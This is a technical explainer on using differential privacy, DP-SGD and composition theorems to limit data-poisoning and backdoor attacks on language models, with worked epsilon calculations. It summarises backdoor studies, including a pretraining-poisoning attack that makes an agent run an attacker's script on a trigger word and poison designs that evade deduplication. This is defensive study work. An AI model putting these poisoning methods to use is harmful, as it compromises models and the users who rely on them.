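The limit on an attacker depends on k, the number of records the attacker controls, and the defender decides what counts as a record. It can be a single training example, a document, everything from one user or everything from one website. The same attack can count as 500 records or as one depending on this definition, so the defender has to choose it together with ε before training.

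### Writing down the threat

The defender starts by writing down who can put data into the training set, by what route and how much. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can place documents with any content in the pretraining text, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker cannot touch the data for later training stages and knows nothing about the model's architecture or the software around it. A defender who relies on differential privacy needs to know the route and the number of records, but can leave out what the attacker knows because the guarantee does not depend on it.

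He also needs to know whether the attacker adds records or alters existing ones, since an alteration counts as two changes under an add/remove guarantee. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is nearly three times the share that Hu and colleagues allow their attacker.

### One account with 500 examples

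Suppose a chatbot learns from its users' conversations, and an attacker submits 500 poisoned examples through one account. If a record is one example, k is 500, and at ε = 1 the group-privacy factor is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to give a useful bound. If a record is everything from one account, k is 1 and the factor is about 2.72.

User-level protection requires more noise than example-level protection for the same ε. The usual method, which Near and colleagues describe in the December 2023 draft of their guidelines for NIST, is to keep at most m examples from each user, either the first m or a random selection, and scale the noise up by m. With a cap of 500, a simple count needs 500 times as much noise, exactly as much as example-level protection with an ε of 1/500. Any gain from changing the unit therefore has to come from a lower cap. With m = 10, the noise grows only tenfold and the attacker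 loses 490 of his 500 examples, but honest users who contribute a lot lose most of theirs too.

For a service with a million examples from 20,000 equally active users, user-level protection makes the noise in an average 50 times larger than example-level protection does, whatever the cap. The noise is as large as it would be if the service had 20,000 records instead of a million.

Some organisations use a cap on ε that resets. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* lists an emoji-suggestion system with ε = 4 per user per day. An attacker who contributes from one account on 50 different days controls 50 records, because each user-day counts as a separate record.

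### Fake accounts, copied documents and shared websites

An account is a reasonable stand-in for a person when the aim is privacy, because few people have a reason to split their data across several accounts, but an attacker does. If he spreads his 500 examples over 500 accounts, k is 500 again, and the defender has added extra noise without getting the protection. In practice, k is the attacker's resources divided by the price of one more unit. If an account costs a dollar and he will spend $1,000, k is 1,000. Requiring a phone number or a payment card raises the price. For fine-tuning data that a company buys from contractors, the natural unit is the contractor, and an attacker would find it hard to pose as 500 different contractors.

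Copied documents cause the same problem on the web. One text on 250 pages makes 250 records unless the defender removes duplicates first. Exact copies are easy to remove, but an attacker can reword them. Hu and colleagues had a language model write poisoned documents that all carried the same instruction in different words, drawing on 500,000 combinations of 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each area and 50 writing styles.

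A filter for near-duplicates can also weaken the guarantee. If it groups similar texts and keeps one from each group, a planted document that resembles two groups may merge them and cause the filter to drop a legitimate document. One planted record then changes two or more records in the filtered data, and the defender has to include those changes in k.

If each web domain counts as one record, an attacker's 250 pages on his own site become a single record, though he can register more domains. All of Wikipedia also becomes one record. This is a strong defence against malicious edits, but it allows Wikipedia no more influence on the model than a site with a single page.

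A unit smaller than a document has the opposite effect. Google's language model VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy at ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so one of average length would count as at least two records.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes to measure how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a simple backdoor. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To detect gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

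They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, however, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

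The group-privacy bound also depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the dataset, so adding clean data does not tighten the bound at a given ε. More clean data helps indirectly, because the same noise then reduces accuracy less.

Other backdoors need many more documents. The news report of poisoning with 0.1% of the pretraining text was based on work by Hu and colleagues, who tried to make an agent download and run the attacker's script whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". In their corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents. For their largest model, the success rate was 92.7% over 32 samples but 50.9% for a single sample, averaged over three training runs.

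With 250 documents, this backdoor scored zero at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger instead, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 samples on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so it is weak evidence of where the threshold lies.

The design of the poisoned documents matters as well as their number. Documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7%, while imitation chat transcripts making up the same share of the corpus reached 3.2%. A better design might need fewer documents than any published attack, so the defender should set k by how many documents an attacker could insert rather than how many known attacks have needed. The published numbers still help to check whether a guarantee is worth having. For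 example, a guarantee that covers only ten documents adds little against a gibberish attack that failed with 100 documents even without a defence.

### Official guidance on epsilon and the unit

Near and colleagues published the final version of their guidelines in March 2025. NIST presents them as a way for organisations to think more consistently about vendors' claims. The 2023 draft describes an ε of at most 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases. It says many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection is less certain, and calls the choice of ε an open question.

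The draft gives firmer guidance on the unit of protection, which it describes as in many ways more important than ε, and recommends user-level protection as the safest default. In its example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. Protecting single purchases hides any one latte, but an observer may still be able to tell whether she bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Those two cases differ by at least 172 records, and protection for single records is similarly weak against a poisoner who controls 172 of them.

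Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave values of ε from 0.001 to 20. Five of them considered values of at most 4 common or ideal, and most supported protection at the level of the user or individual. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that developers commonly train large models with large privacy parameters, which makes the guarantee less informative.

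All this advice is about privacy. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) lists considerations that should influence ε, including the law, the sensitivity of the data and who will see the results. It omits the number of records that one hostile person can plant, which matters more for poisoning than anything on the list.

### What a privacy budget proves against 250 documents

To limit the combined effect of 250 documents to a factor of e, a defender needs ε = 1/250 = 0.004 per document. At ε = 2, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10²¹⁷. A budget that is reasonable for privacy can therefore provide no useful guarantee against an attack like that of Souly and colleagues. The attack might still fail against a model trained with such a budget, but only experiments could show that.

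Gaussian differential privacy describes the noise more exactly, but its guarantee is still too weak to limit the effect of 250 documents. It uses a single number, μ, and guarantees that telling neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal distribution from the same distribution shifted by μ. For datasets that differ in k records, the shift is kμ. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) recommends μ = ε/5 as a conservative equivalent of pure differential privacy. For ε = 2 this gives μ = 0.4, so 250 documents allow a shift of 100 standard deviations, which is enough to make practically any outcome near certain.

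Kulynych and Honkela also offer a looser rule, μ = ε/3, for settings where low-probability events can be ignored. It is unsuitable for defending against backdoors, because the behaviour a backdoor aims to produce is normally very rare after clean training. By their figures, at μ = 1 one record can make a 1% outcome about nine times as likely, but a 0.001% outcome 55 times as likely.

An ε of 0.004 is practical for some computations. A count of a million records requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 354, which hardly matters. Training a neural network at that level is much harder, because it adds noise to a long vector at every step.

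### Solving for epsilon

Once the defender has fixed k, he chooses the highest probability of the bad outcome that he will tolerate, p\*, and estimates its probability after clean training, p₀. With δ = 0, the group-privacy bound then requires

ε ≤ ln(p\*/p₀)/k.

The table gives the largest ε that keeps the probability of the bad outcome at or below 1%.

| Units the attacker controls | p₀ = 0.1% | p₀ = one in a million | p₀ = 10⁻¹⁴ |
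|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9.2 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 0.0092 | 0.037 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.0046 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 500,000 | 0.0000046 | 0.000018 | 0.000055 |

The first two rows contain values that developers already use for privacy. Against the single account with 500 examples, user-level protection with ε = 2.3 would be enough even at the highest baseline. If the attacker opens 500 accounts, the defender needs ε = 0.0046.

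The last column is for behaviour that a clean model could produce only by extraordinary coincidence. If the attacker's command contains a web address with a random ten-letter string that appears nowhere in the clean data, a model guessing at random has a chance of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ of writing it. Hu and colleagues found no such command in any sample from their clean models, but they trained only one clean model of each size, so their measurements cannot confirm a baseline this low. Lowering the baseline from 0.1% to 10⁻¹⁴ raises the permitted ε only twelvefold.

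If δ is positive, the defender has to reserve part of the tolerated probability for it. The NIST draft calls δ = 10⁻⁵ reasonable in most cases when converting other guarantees to (ε, δ) form. For 250 documents with ε = 0.0092 and a baseline of 0.1%, that δ raises the cap from 1% to nearly 2%. Keeping the cap at 1% and reserving a tenth of it for δ gives ε = 0.0088 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

With a Gaussian guarantee, it is better to solve for μ directly:

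μ ≤ (Φ⁻¹(p\*) − Φ⁻¹(p₀))/k.

For one account and a baseline of 0.1%, this allows μ = 0.76, or ε of about 3.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula would require ε = 2.3 at the same δ, which means adding about a third more noise.

If the resulting ε is too small to train a useful model, reducing k usually helps most. Cutting k from 250 to 10, for example by verifying contributors, allows an ε 25 times as large. With a baseline risk of 0.1%, accepting a 10% risk instead of 1% only doubles the allowed ε.

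## Training with clipped and noised gradients

A defender who has chosen a unit of protection and a target ε needs a training algorithm that meets them. For neural networks this is usually DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent that limits each record's influence at every step of training. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) gave it its standard form in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. They also considered training as usual and adding noise to the finished weights, as output perturbation does for logistic regression. But nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move the final weights of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

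### One step of DP-SGD

The gradient of a record is a vector with one coordinate per weight, showing how quickly the model's loss on that record would rise if the weight increased. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the weights the opposite way. One step of DP-SGD on N records works as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch independently with probability q = L/N, so that the batch contains L records on average.
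2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Replace each g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by L and move the weights against the result, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η.

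Adding or removing a record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, so this step is the Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C. If a record is replaced instead, the sensitivity is 2C. Step 5 uses only the noisy sum, so a developer can use another optimiser, such as Adam, without weakening the guarantee. The divisor is the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether a particular record is present.

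### A poisoned gradient in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights and a batch has ten records. Nine honest records each have the gradient (1, 0), and an attacker's record has the gradient (−30, 40), which has length 50. Without clipping, the gradients sum to (−21, 40), compared with (9, 0) for the honest records alone. The attacker's record reverses the direction in which the first weight moves and causes a large change in the second, which the honest records would leave unchanged.

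With C = 1, clipping leaves the honest gradients unchanged and shrinks the poisoned one to (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is now (8.4, 0.8), which points about five degrees away from the honest direction. A longer poisoned gradient in the same direction would have the same effect, because clipping would also shrink it to length 1.

With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the noise is (0.5, −1.3), so that the noisy sum is (8.9, −0.5). The nine honest records alone would have given the same sum if the noise had been (−0.1, −0.5). This sum is about 2.3 times as likely without the poisoned record as with it. If the poisoned record was equally likely to be in the batch or absent, someone who knew all ten gradients but saw only the noisy sum could guess correctly which was the case 69% of the time at σ = 1, and 55% of the time at σ = 4.

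Clipping limits how far one record can push the weights in one step, and noise makes the remaining push hard to distinguish from chance. Clipping alone gives no finite ε, because without noise the sum is exactly (9, 0) or exactly (8.4, 0.8), and the second value can occur only if the poisoned record is present. Random batches do not solve this problem. At q = 0.01, a record has a more than 99.99% chance of entering at least one of 1,000 batches, so for known starting weights δ would have to be almost 1. In an experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) with C fixed at 1, ε was 6 at σ = 1, 1,311 at σ = 0.1 and infinite at σ = 0.

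### Pushing the same way at every step

The noise points in a new random direction at each step, but an attacker can design a record whose gradient keeps pointing the same way. Over T steps, the record enters about TL/N batches and moves the weights by at most ηC/L each time, or ηTC/N in total. Independent noise partly cancels out, so in any one direction its total has a standard deviation of only ησC√T/L. Dividing the first total by the second gives

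q√T/σ.

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, one record can shift the weights by a quarter of a standard deviation of the noise. Twenty records that push in the same direction can shift them by five standard deviations. This calculation assumes a constant learning rate and leaves out the effect of each push on later gradients, which a full privacy analysis has to include.

If an attacker tries to degrade the whole model, training on clean records may counteract the attack, because the loss on those records rises as the attack succeeds. Clean records are less effective against a backdoor. If none of them contains the trigger, they do little to correct the model's response to it.

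### Settings and their effects

The clipping norm C does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C, but it does affect how much a poisoned record can contribute compared with an honest one. With C = 10, the sum in the example would be (3, 8), mostly from the attacker, and the noise in each coordinate would have a standard deviation of 10, which is larger than the honest signal. If C is very small, clipping shrinks nearly every gradient to the same length, and the average may point away from the true one. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Some newer methods rescale every gradient to a fixed length, so there is no threshold to tune.

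A larger noise multiplier σ lowers ε but makes each update less accurate. The loss of accuracy also depends on the batch size L, because the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/L, where C is the clipping norm. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call σ/L the noise-batch ratio (taking C as 1) and find it a better guide to learning performance than σ.

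Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient, but they also include each record more often, which raises ε. When σ is well above 1, keeping ε fixed requires raising σ almost in proportion to L, so the noise hardly falls any further. More data helps because it lowers q for a given batch size. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size for classifying handwritten digits was roughly √N. Developers of private language models use far larger batches.

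More steps give the model more chances to learn, but ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and so does an attacker's steady push relative to the noise. With ε and the amount of computation fixed, a developer therefore has to balance model size, batch size and steps. McKenna, Huang and colleagues compared three configurations that used the same amount of computation to train BERT, a family of language models that fill in missing words. One configuration, with 335 million parameters, 7,500 steps and batches of 1,295, was close to what a developer would choose without privacy, and it performed very poorly at most values of ε. A configuration chosen with their scaling laws matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation.

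Pretraining a model on public data improves accuracy because the model has less to learn during private training. Abadi and colleagues pretrained the image-processing layers of one classifier on a public dataset and trained only the remaining layers privately. In language experiments, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) found that the mixture of public pretraining data mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning data.

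Pretraining on public data and then fine-tuning with differential privacy is a good tradeoff for privacy but can be a bad one for security, because private fine-tuning does not limit the influence of documents planted in the pretraining text. A defender who wants both accuracy and protection should pretrain on data from trusted sources, not just any public data.

Training fewer weights also reduces the damage from noise. With d weights, the noise vector has a length of about σC√d, or 1,000C for a million weights at σ = 1, while each record contributes at most C. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when noise dominates, scaling the learning rate to keep the total update the same size makes the useful part of the update shrink as layers widen. A learning rate tuned on a small model then fails on a large one. However,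 Abadi and colleagues found that widening their small network did not reduce its accuracy.

One popular method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to *DP-SelFT* (2026), noise harms this method less than it harms training every weight, but private LoRA can still lose several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The formula for ε does not include the number of trained weights, so LoRA improves accuracy at a given limit on influence without tightening that limit.

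### Errors that void the guarantee

Unlike most programming errors, an error in private training often makes the model better, because the program adds too little noise. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) warn in *JAX-Privacy*, which describes Google's library for private training, that a flawed mechanism often works "too well": training runs smoothly, accuracy improves and nothing shows that the privacy guarantee has been lost. Developers therefore have to look for these errors in the code.

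The most common one concerns how the program forms batches. Ordinary training shuffles the data and cuts it into batches of equal size. This is faster than the Poisson sampling in step 1, which the usual privacy analysis assumes. With q = 0.01, Poisson sampling has a 37% chance of leaving a given record out of all 100 batches in a pass through the data, but shuffling puts it in exactly one. Abadi and colleagues themselves shuffled the data but assumed independent sampling in the analysis. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) found that most implementations did the same in some form, and *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) observes that many large ones still shuffle.

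Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the consequences by testing how well an adversary could tell whether a target record was in the data. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0 and batches of 100, the true ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, the measured value was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. Some programs form the batches first and then shuffle only their order. For this variant, the measured value was 1.00 when the claimed ε was 0.1.

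Counting the records in each batch is a quick way to check for Poisson sampling. With q = 0.01 and an expected batch size of 600, the count should have a standard deviation of about 24. If every batch contains exactly 600 real records, the program is not using Poisson sampling. The count should exclude dummy records, which some correct programs add to pad batches to a fixed size.

Batch normalisation lets one poisoned record change the gradients of all the others, because it rescales each record's internal values by the mean and variance of the whole batch. Clipping limits the length of each gradient but doesn't stop it from reversing direction. Adding a poisoned record to nine others could therefore change the sum of the clipped gradients by up to 19C, but the noise is scaled for a change of only C. The layer also stores running averages of the batch statistics in the model without adding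 noise. To detect the problem, a developer can alter one record and check whether any other record's gradient changes. Layers that normalise each record separately avoid it.

Developers also often clip once per batch, as ordinary training does to keep learning stable. In the example, clipping the whole sum (−21, 40) to length 1 gives about (−0.46, 0.89), close to the attacker's direction, while the honest records alone would give (1, 0). If the program then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the amount intended for an average of ten clipped gradients, the two results are about 17 standard deviations apart. A related mistake is to clip each of D layers to length C but add noise as if the whole gradient had length at most C, when it can be as long as C√D.

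Preprocessing counts toward the privacy budget if it learns anything from the training data. Abadi and colleagues compressed their images using directions computed from the training set, so they added noise to that computation and included its privacy loss in the total. Scaling inputs by the dataset's average, or using the dataset to choose a vocabulary or select features, also needs to be accounted for, because a poisoned record can influence every later gradient through the result. A reviewer can find preprocessing that was left out by listing every file the training program reads and checking which data produced it.

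A poisoner can also target edge cases that honest data rarely triggers. A record that makes the gradient overflow may produce a NaN (not-a-number) value, which ordinary clipping code can pass into the gradient sum. *JAX-Privacy* explicitly handles such gradients, as well as empty batches.

### What private training costs in accuracy

The largest published test of DP-SGD on a language model is VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025, *VaultGemma*) report training all of its billion parameters privately, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They used a noise multiplier of 0.614 and trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences. This comes to about 53 trillion tokens including repeats, or about 53,000 per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for training without privacy. They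 used a form of Poisson sampling that pads or truncates batches to a fixed size, and accounted for this when calculating the privacy guarantee.

The guarantee applies to the sequences Google made by sampling documents from its sources and packing them together. Repeated sequences count as separate records, and the sampling could include one document up to seven times, so a poisoned document that fills two sequences could count as 14 records. The stated ε doesn't cover the packing or the tokenizer, an existing program for splitting text into tokens that Google had built without differential privacy.

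Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma with a non-private Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
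| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The loss is largest on TriviaQA, where the model must recall individual facts. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar gap when models wrote encyclopaedia articles and an automated checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. On science topics, the checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although GPT-2 predates the Wikipedia articles. Newer training methods may explain part of Gemma 3's lead. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%.

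VaultGemma still appears to be the largest language model trained privately from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026. McKenna, Huang and colleagues explain why larger ones are hard to build. In their experiments, the best model size for a given amount of computation was typically at least ten times smaller with privacy than without. Extra computation also eventually stopped helping. With 100 million records and ε = 1, there was little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. These figures are extrapolated from results on BERT models, so they only roughly apply to other designs.

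Private fine-tuning reduces performance less in absolute terms, but it can lose most of what the new data would have taught. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on recent Wikipedia articles. On AI topics it could not have seen before, non-private fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning reached 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model trained at the stricter setting was no better than the original. The noise left the model's knowledge from pretraining largely unchanged.

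Teaching a model human preferences with differential privacy has also proved difficult. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model identified the preferred answer 64% of the time after ordinary training, but 55% after DP-SGD with ε = 16. Guessing would give 50%. Private training also took six times as long. *JAX-Privacy* reports a smaller slowdown for transformers on a single machine, where private training ran at 62% to 75% of ordinary speed.

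Differentially private training makes true facts hard to learn for the same reason that it restrains planted ones. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, each appearing 1 to 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those with 60 copies. Group privacy gives no useful limit for 60 records at that ε, so the noise suppressed the facts far more than the formal guarantee ensures. However, the dataset was tiny, with about 580 sentences per epoch by the stated counts. A large dataset needs much less noise in the average gradient for the same ε, so 60 copies might have more effect there.

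Repetition also matters for the evidence that VaultGemma does not memorise its data. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

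## How losses add up: the composition theorems

DP-SGD uses the same records thousands of times in one training run. Each step is a private computation with its own small privacy loss, and a poisoned record can influence any step. Composition theorems give an upper bound on the total loss. The simplest one adds up the epsilons, which is safe but often greatly overestimates the loss. Later theorems give much smaller bounds for the same noise.

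### Why losses accumulate

In the mail-service example, one fake complaint raised the probability of a block from 48% to 52% at ε = 0.1. If the service instead makes 100 noisy counts of the same complaints and uses their average, most of the noise cancels out, and the fake complaint raises the probability from 36% to 64%.

Let P(y) be the probability of an output y on one dataset and Q(y) its probability on a neighbouring one. The privacy loss of y is the log likelihood ratio, ln(P(y)/Q(y)). A large positive loss means that y is strong evidence for the first dataset. When two computations draw independent noise, the probabilities of their outputs multiply, so the log ratios add:

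ln(P₁(y₁)P₂(y₂) / Q₁(y₁)Q₂(y₂)) = ln(P₁(y₁)/Q₁(y₁)) + ln(P₂(y₂)/Q₂(y₂)).

In the randomised-response survey, each answer has a loss of ln 3 or −ln 3. If the interviewer asks the question twice, with fresh coin tosses each time, a respondent with the habit says "yes" twice with probability 9/16, and one without it with probability 1/16. Two "yes" answers therefore have a loss of ln 9 = 2 ln 3. The losses from a "yes" and a "no" cancel to zero.

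The privacy loss is random because the output is random. Steinke's *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) builds the whole theory on the distribution of this loss. The theorems below differ mainly in how much information about that distribution they retain.

### Adding the epsilons and deltas

Under basic composition, k computations that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private (*Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, 2021). If their parameters differ, the total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons and the total delta is the sum of the deltas.

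The proof for two computations is short. Let the first produce y and the second produce z, possibly after looking at y, and let S be a set of bad pairs (y, z). For a given y, let a(y) be the probability that the second computation completes a bad pair on the poisoned data, and b(y) the same probability on clean data. Since a(y) cannot exceed one, the second guarantee gives

a(y) ≤ min(1, e^(ε₂) · b(y)) + δ₂.

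The minimum is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on y. The first guarantee limits the probability that this number exceeds any given threshold. Integrating that limit over thresholds from 0 to 1 shows that the number's average on poisoned data is at most e^(ε₁) times its average on clean data, plus δ₁. The probability of a bad pair after poisoning is therefore at most e^(ε₁+ε₂) times its clean probability, plus δ₁ + δ₂. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of computations.

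With δ = 0, no general bound can be smaller than this sum. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise. Suppose a defender publishes 100 counts, each with ε = 0.1, and one record raises every count by one. If every published count is at or above its true value on the poisoned data, each has a loss of exactly 0.1, and the total is 10. This happens only if all 100 noise terms are positive, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Pure differential privacy must cover even this event, but a small δ lets the defender ignore it.

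### Growth with the square root

With ε = 0.1, the loss from one use lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and averages at most ε²/2 = 0.005. Over 100 independent uses, the total loss averages at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 1. The worst-case total, 100 × 0.1 = 10, is at least nine standard deviations above the average.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and differential privacy*, turned this observation into the theorem now known as advanced composition. For any δ′ > 0, T uses of (ε, δ)-differentially private computations satisfy (ε′, Tδ + δ′) with

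ε′ = √(2T ln(1/δ′)) · ε + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for chance variation in the total loss, and the second bounds its average. When ε is small, the first term dominates and the parameter "increases only with the square root of the number of stages" (Smith, 2025, *Lecture 10*). Steinke proves a sharper version in which Tε²/2 replaces the second term.

The table gives the total ε for two cases in which each use has δ = 0. The total δ is also 0 for the simple sum, but the other methods allow a total δ of 10⁻⁵.

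| Method | 100 uses at ε = 0.1 | 10 uses at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 10 | 10 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 | 5.9 | 32 |
| Steinke's version | 5.3 | 20 |
| Rényi accounting | 4.6 | 10 |
| Optimal composition | 4.3 | 10 |

In the first case, the best method reduces the factor for one poisoned record from about 22,000 to 74. In the second, no method improves on the sum, because ten uses at ε = 1 are too few for the losses to average out. With randomised response, all ten answers agree 4.4% of the time, and a δ of 10⁻⁵ lets the defender ignore only much rarer events.

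At ε = 0.1, the 2010 formula gives a smaller bound than the sum, Tε, from 29 uses onwards. When ε is above ln 2 (about 0.69), the formula always gives a larger bound, because its second term alone exceeds Tε. Both bounds are valid, so a defender can calculate both and quote the smaller.

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Each step of DP-SGD computes gradients at the weights that the previous steps produced, so a poisoned record that shifts the weights early in training can change how every later record affects the model. The composition theorems still apply, because each step's guarantee holds for any starting weights. In the proof above, the second computation could depend on y for the same reason, and Steinke extends the sharper bound to this adaptive case.

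The basic and advanced theorems let the developer choose each computation after seeing earlier results, but they assume that he fixed its ε and δ in advance. If he also uses earlier results to set ε and δ or to decide when to stop, he needs further rules. These matter mostly for repeated training runs.

### Computations on disjoint data

Parallel composition applies when a developer splits the records into disjoint parts and runs one private computation on each. A planted record then affects only the part it lands in, so under the add/remove relation the total ε is the largest of the separate epsilons, not their sum. Under replacement, the new version of a record may land in a different part from the old one, so two parts can change and their epsilons add. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) combines parallel composition with the Gaussian accounting described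 below.

The rule that assigns records to parts must place each record without reference to the others. Cutting a sorted list into ten equal parts violates this requirement, because a record planted near the front can push one record across each later boundary. Records can instead be assigned by a hash of their contents, but an attacker who knows the hash function can choose which part his records land in.

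### The best possible bound from epsilon and delta

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the exact total privacy loss for T computations with the same ε and δ. The worst case is a version of randomised response. On a given pair of neighbouring datasets, any computation that satisfies (ε, δ) behaves like this randomised response followed by some processing of the answer. Processing cannot increase the loss, so it is enough to analyse T randomised answers.

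For δ = 0, each answer points towards the true dataset with probability r = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If j of the T answers do so, the total loss is (2j − T)ε. For a target ε′, the smallest possible δ′ is

δ′ = Σ_j C(T, j) · r^j · (1 − r)^(T−j) · max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2j−T)ε)),

where C(T, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from T. In the tests in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), this saved 30% to 40% of ε compared with advanced composition. In the 100-use example above, it saves about a quarter.

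Murtagh and Vadhan showed that computing the exact optimum is #P-hard when the uses have different parameters, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. They also gave an efficient approximation. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) gives an algorithm for when some uses have one ε and the rest have another. It returns every valid pair of ε and δ at once, whereas earlier work returned one ε for a chosen δ.

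The optimal theorem gives the tightest limit possible when only the ε and δ of each use are known. As with group privacy, knowing the noise distribution gives a tighter one. For example, a count with Gaussian noise of σ = 3.73 just meets ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. For ten such counts, the optimal theorem gives a total ε of about 10, with a δ of at least 10⁻⁴, while an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives ε = 3.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

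### Rényi accounting

Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017, keeps track of averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. For an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence between P and Q is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^α],

where y comes from Q. For independent computations the ratios multiply, and so do these averages, so D_α is the sum of the separate divergences. A developer adds up the losses at many values of α during training and converts to ε only once, at the end. Abadi and colleagues had already used an equivalent method, the moments accountant, for DP-SGD in 2016.

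Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, uses this conversion:

ε = D_α + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(αδ)/(α − 1).

The bound holds for every order α, so the developer picks the one that gives the smallest ε. High orders give more weight to rare outputs with large losses, so they suit a very small δ.

Rényi accounting is simple and gives a proven bound, but converting the result to epsilon and delta loses information. In the 100-use example it gives an epsilon of 4.6, while the optimum is 4.3. Bok notes that a better conversion appeared in 2026 and would in principle tighten such results.

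### Gaussian differential privacy

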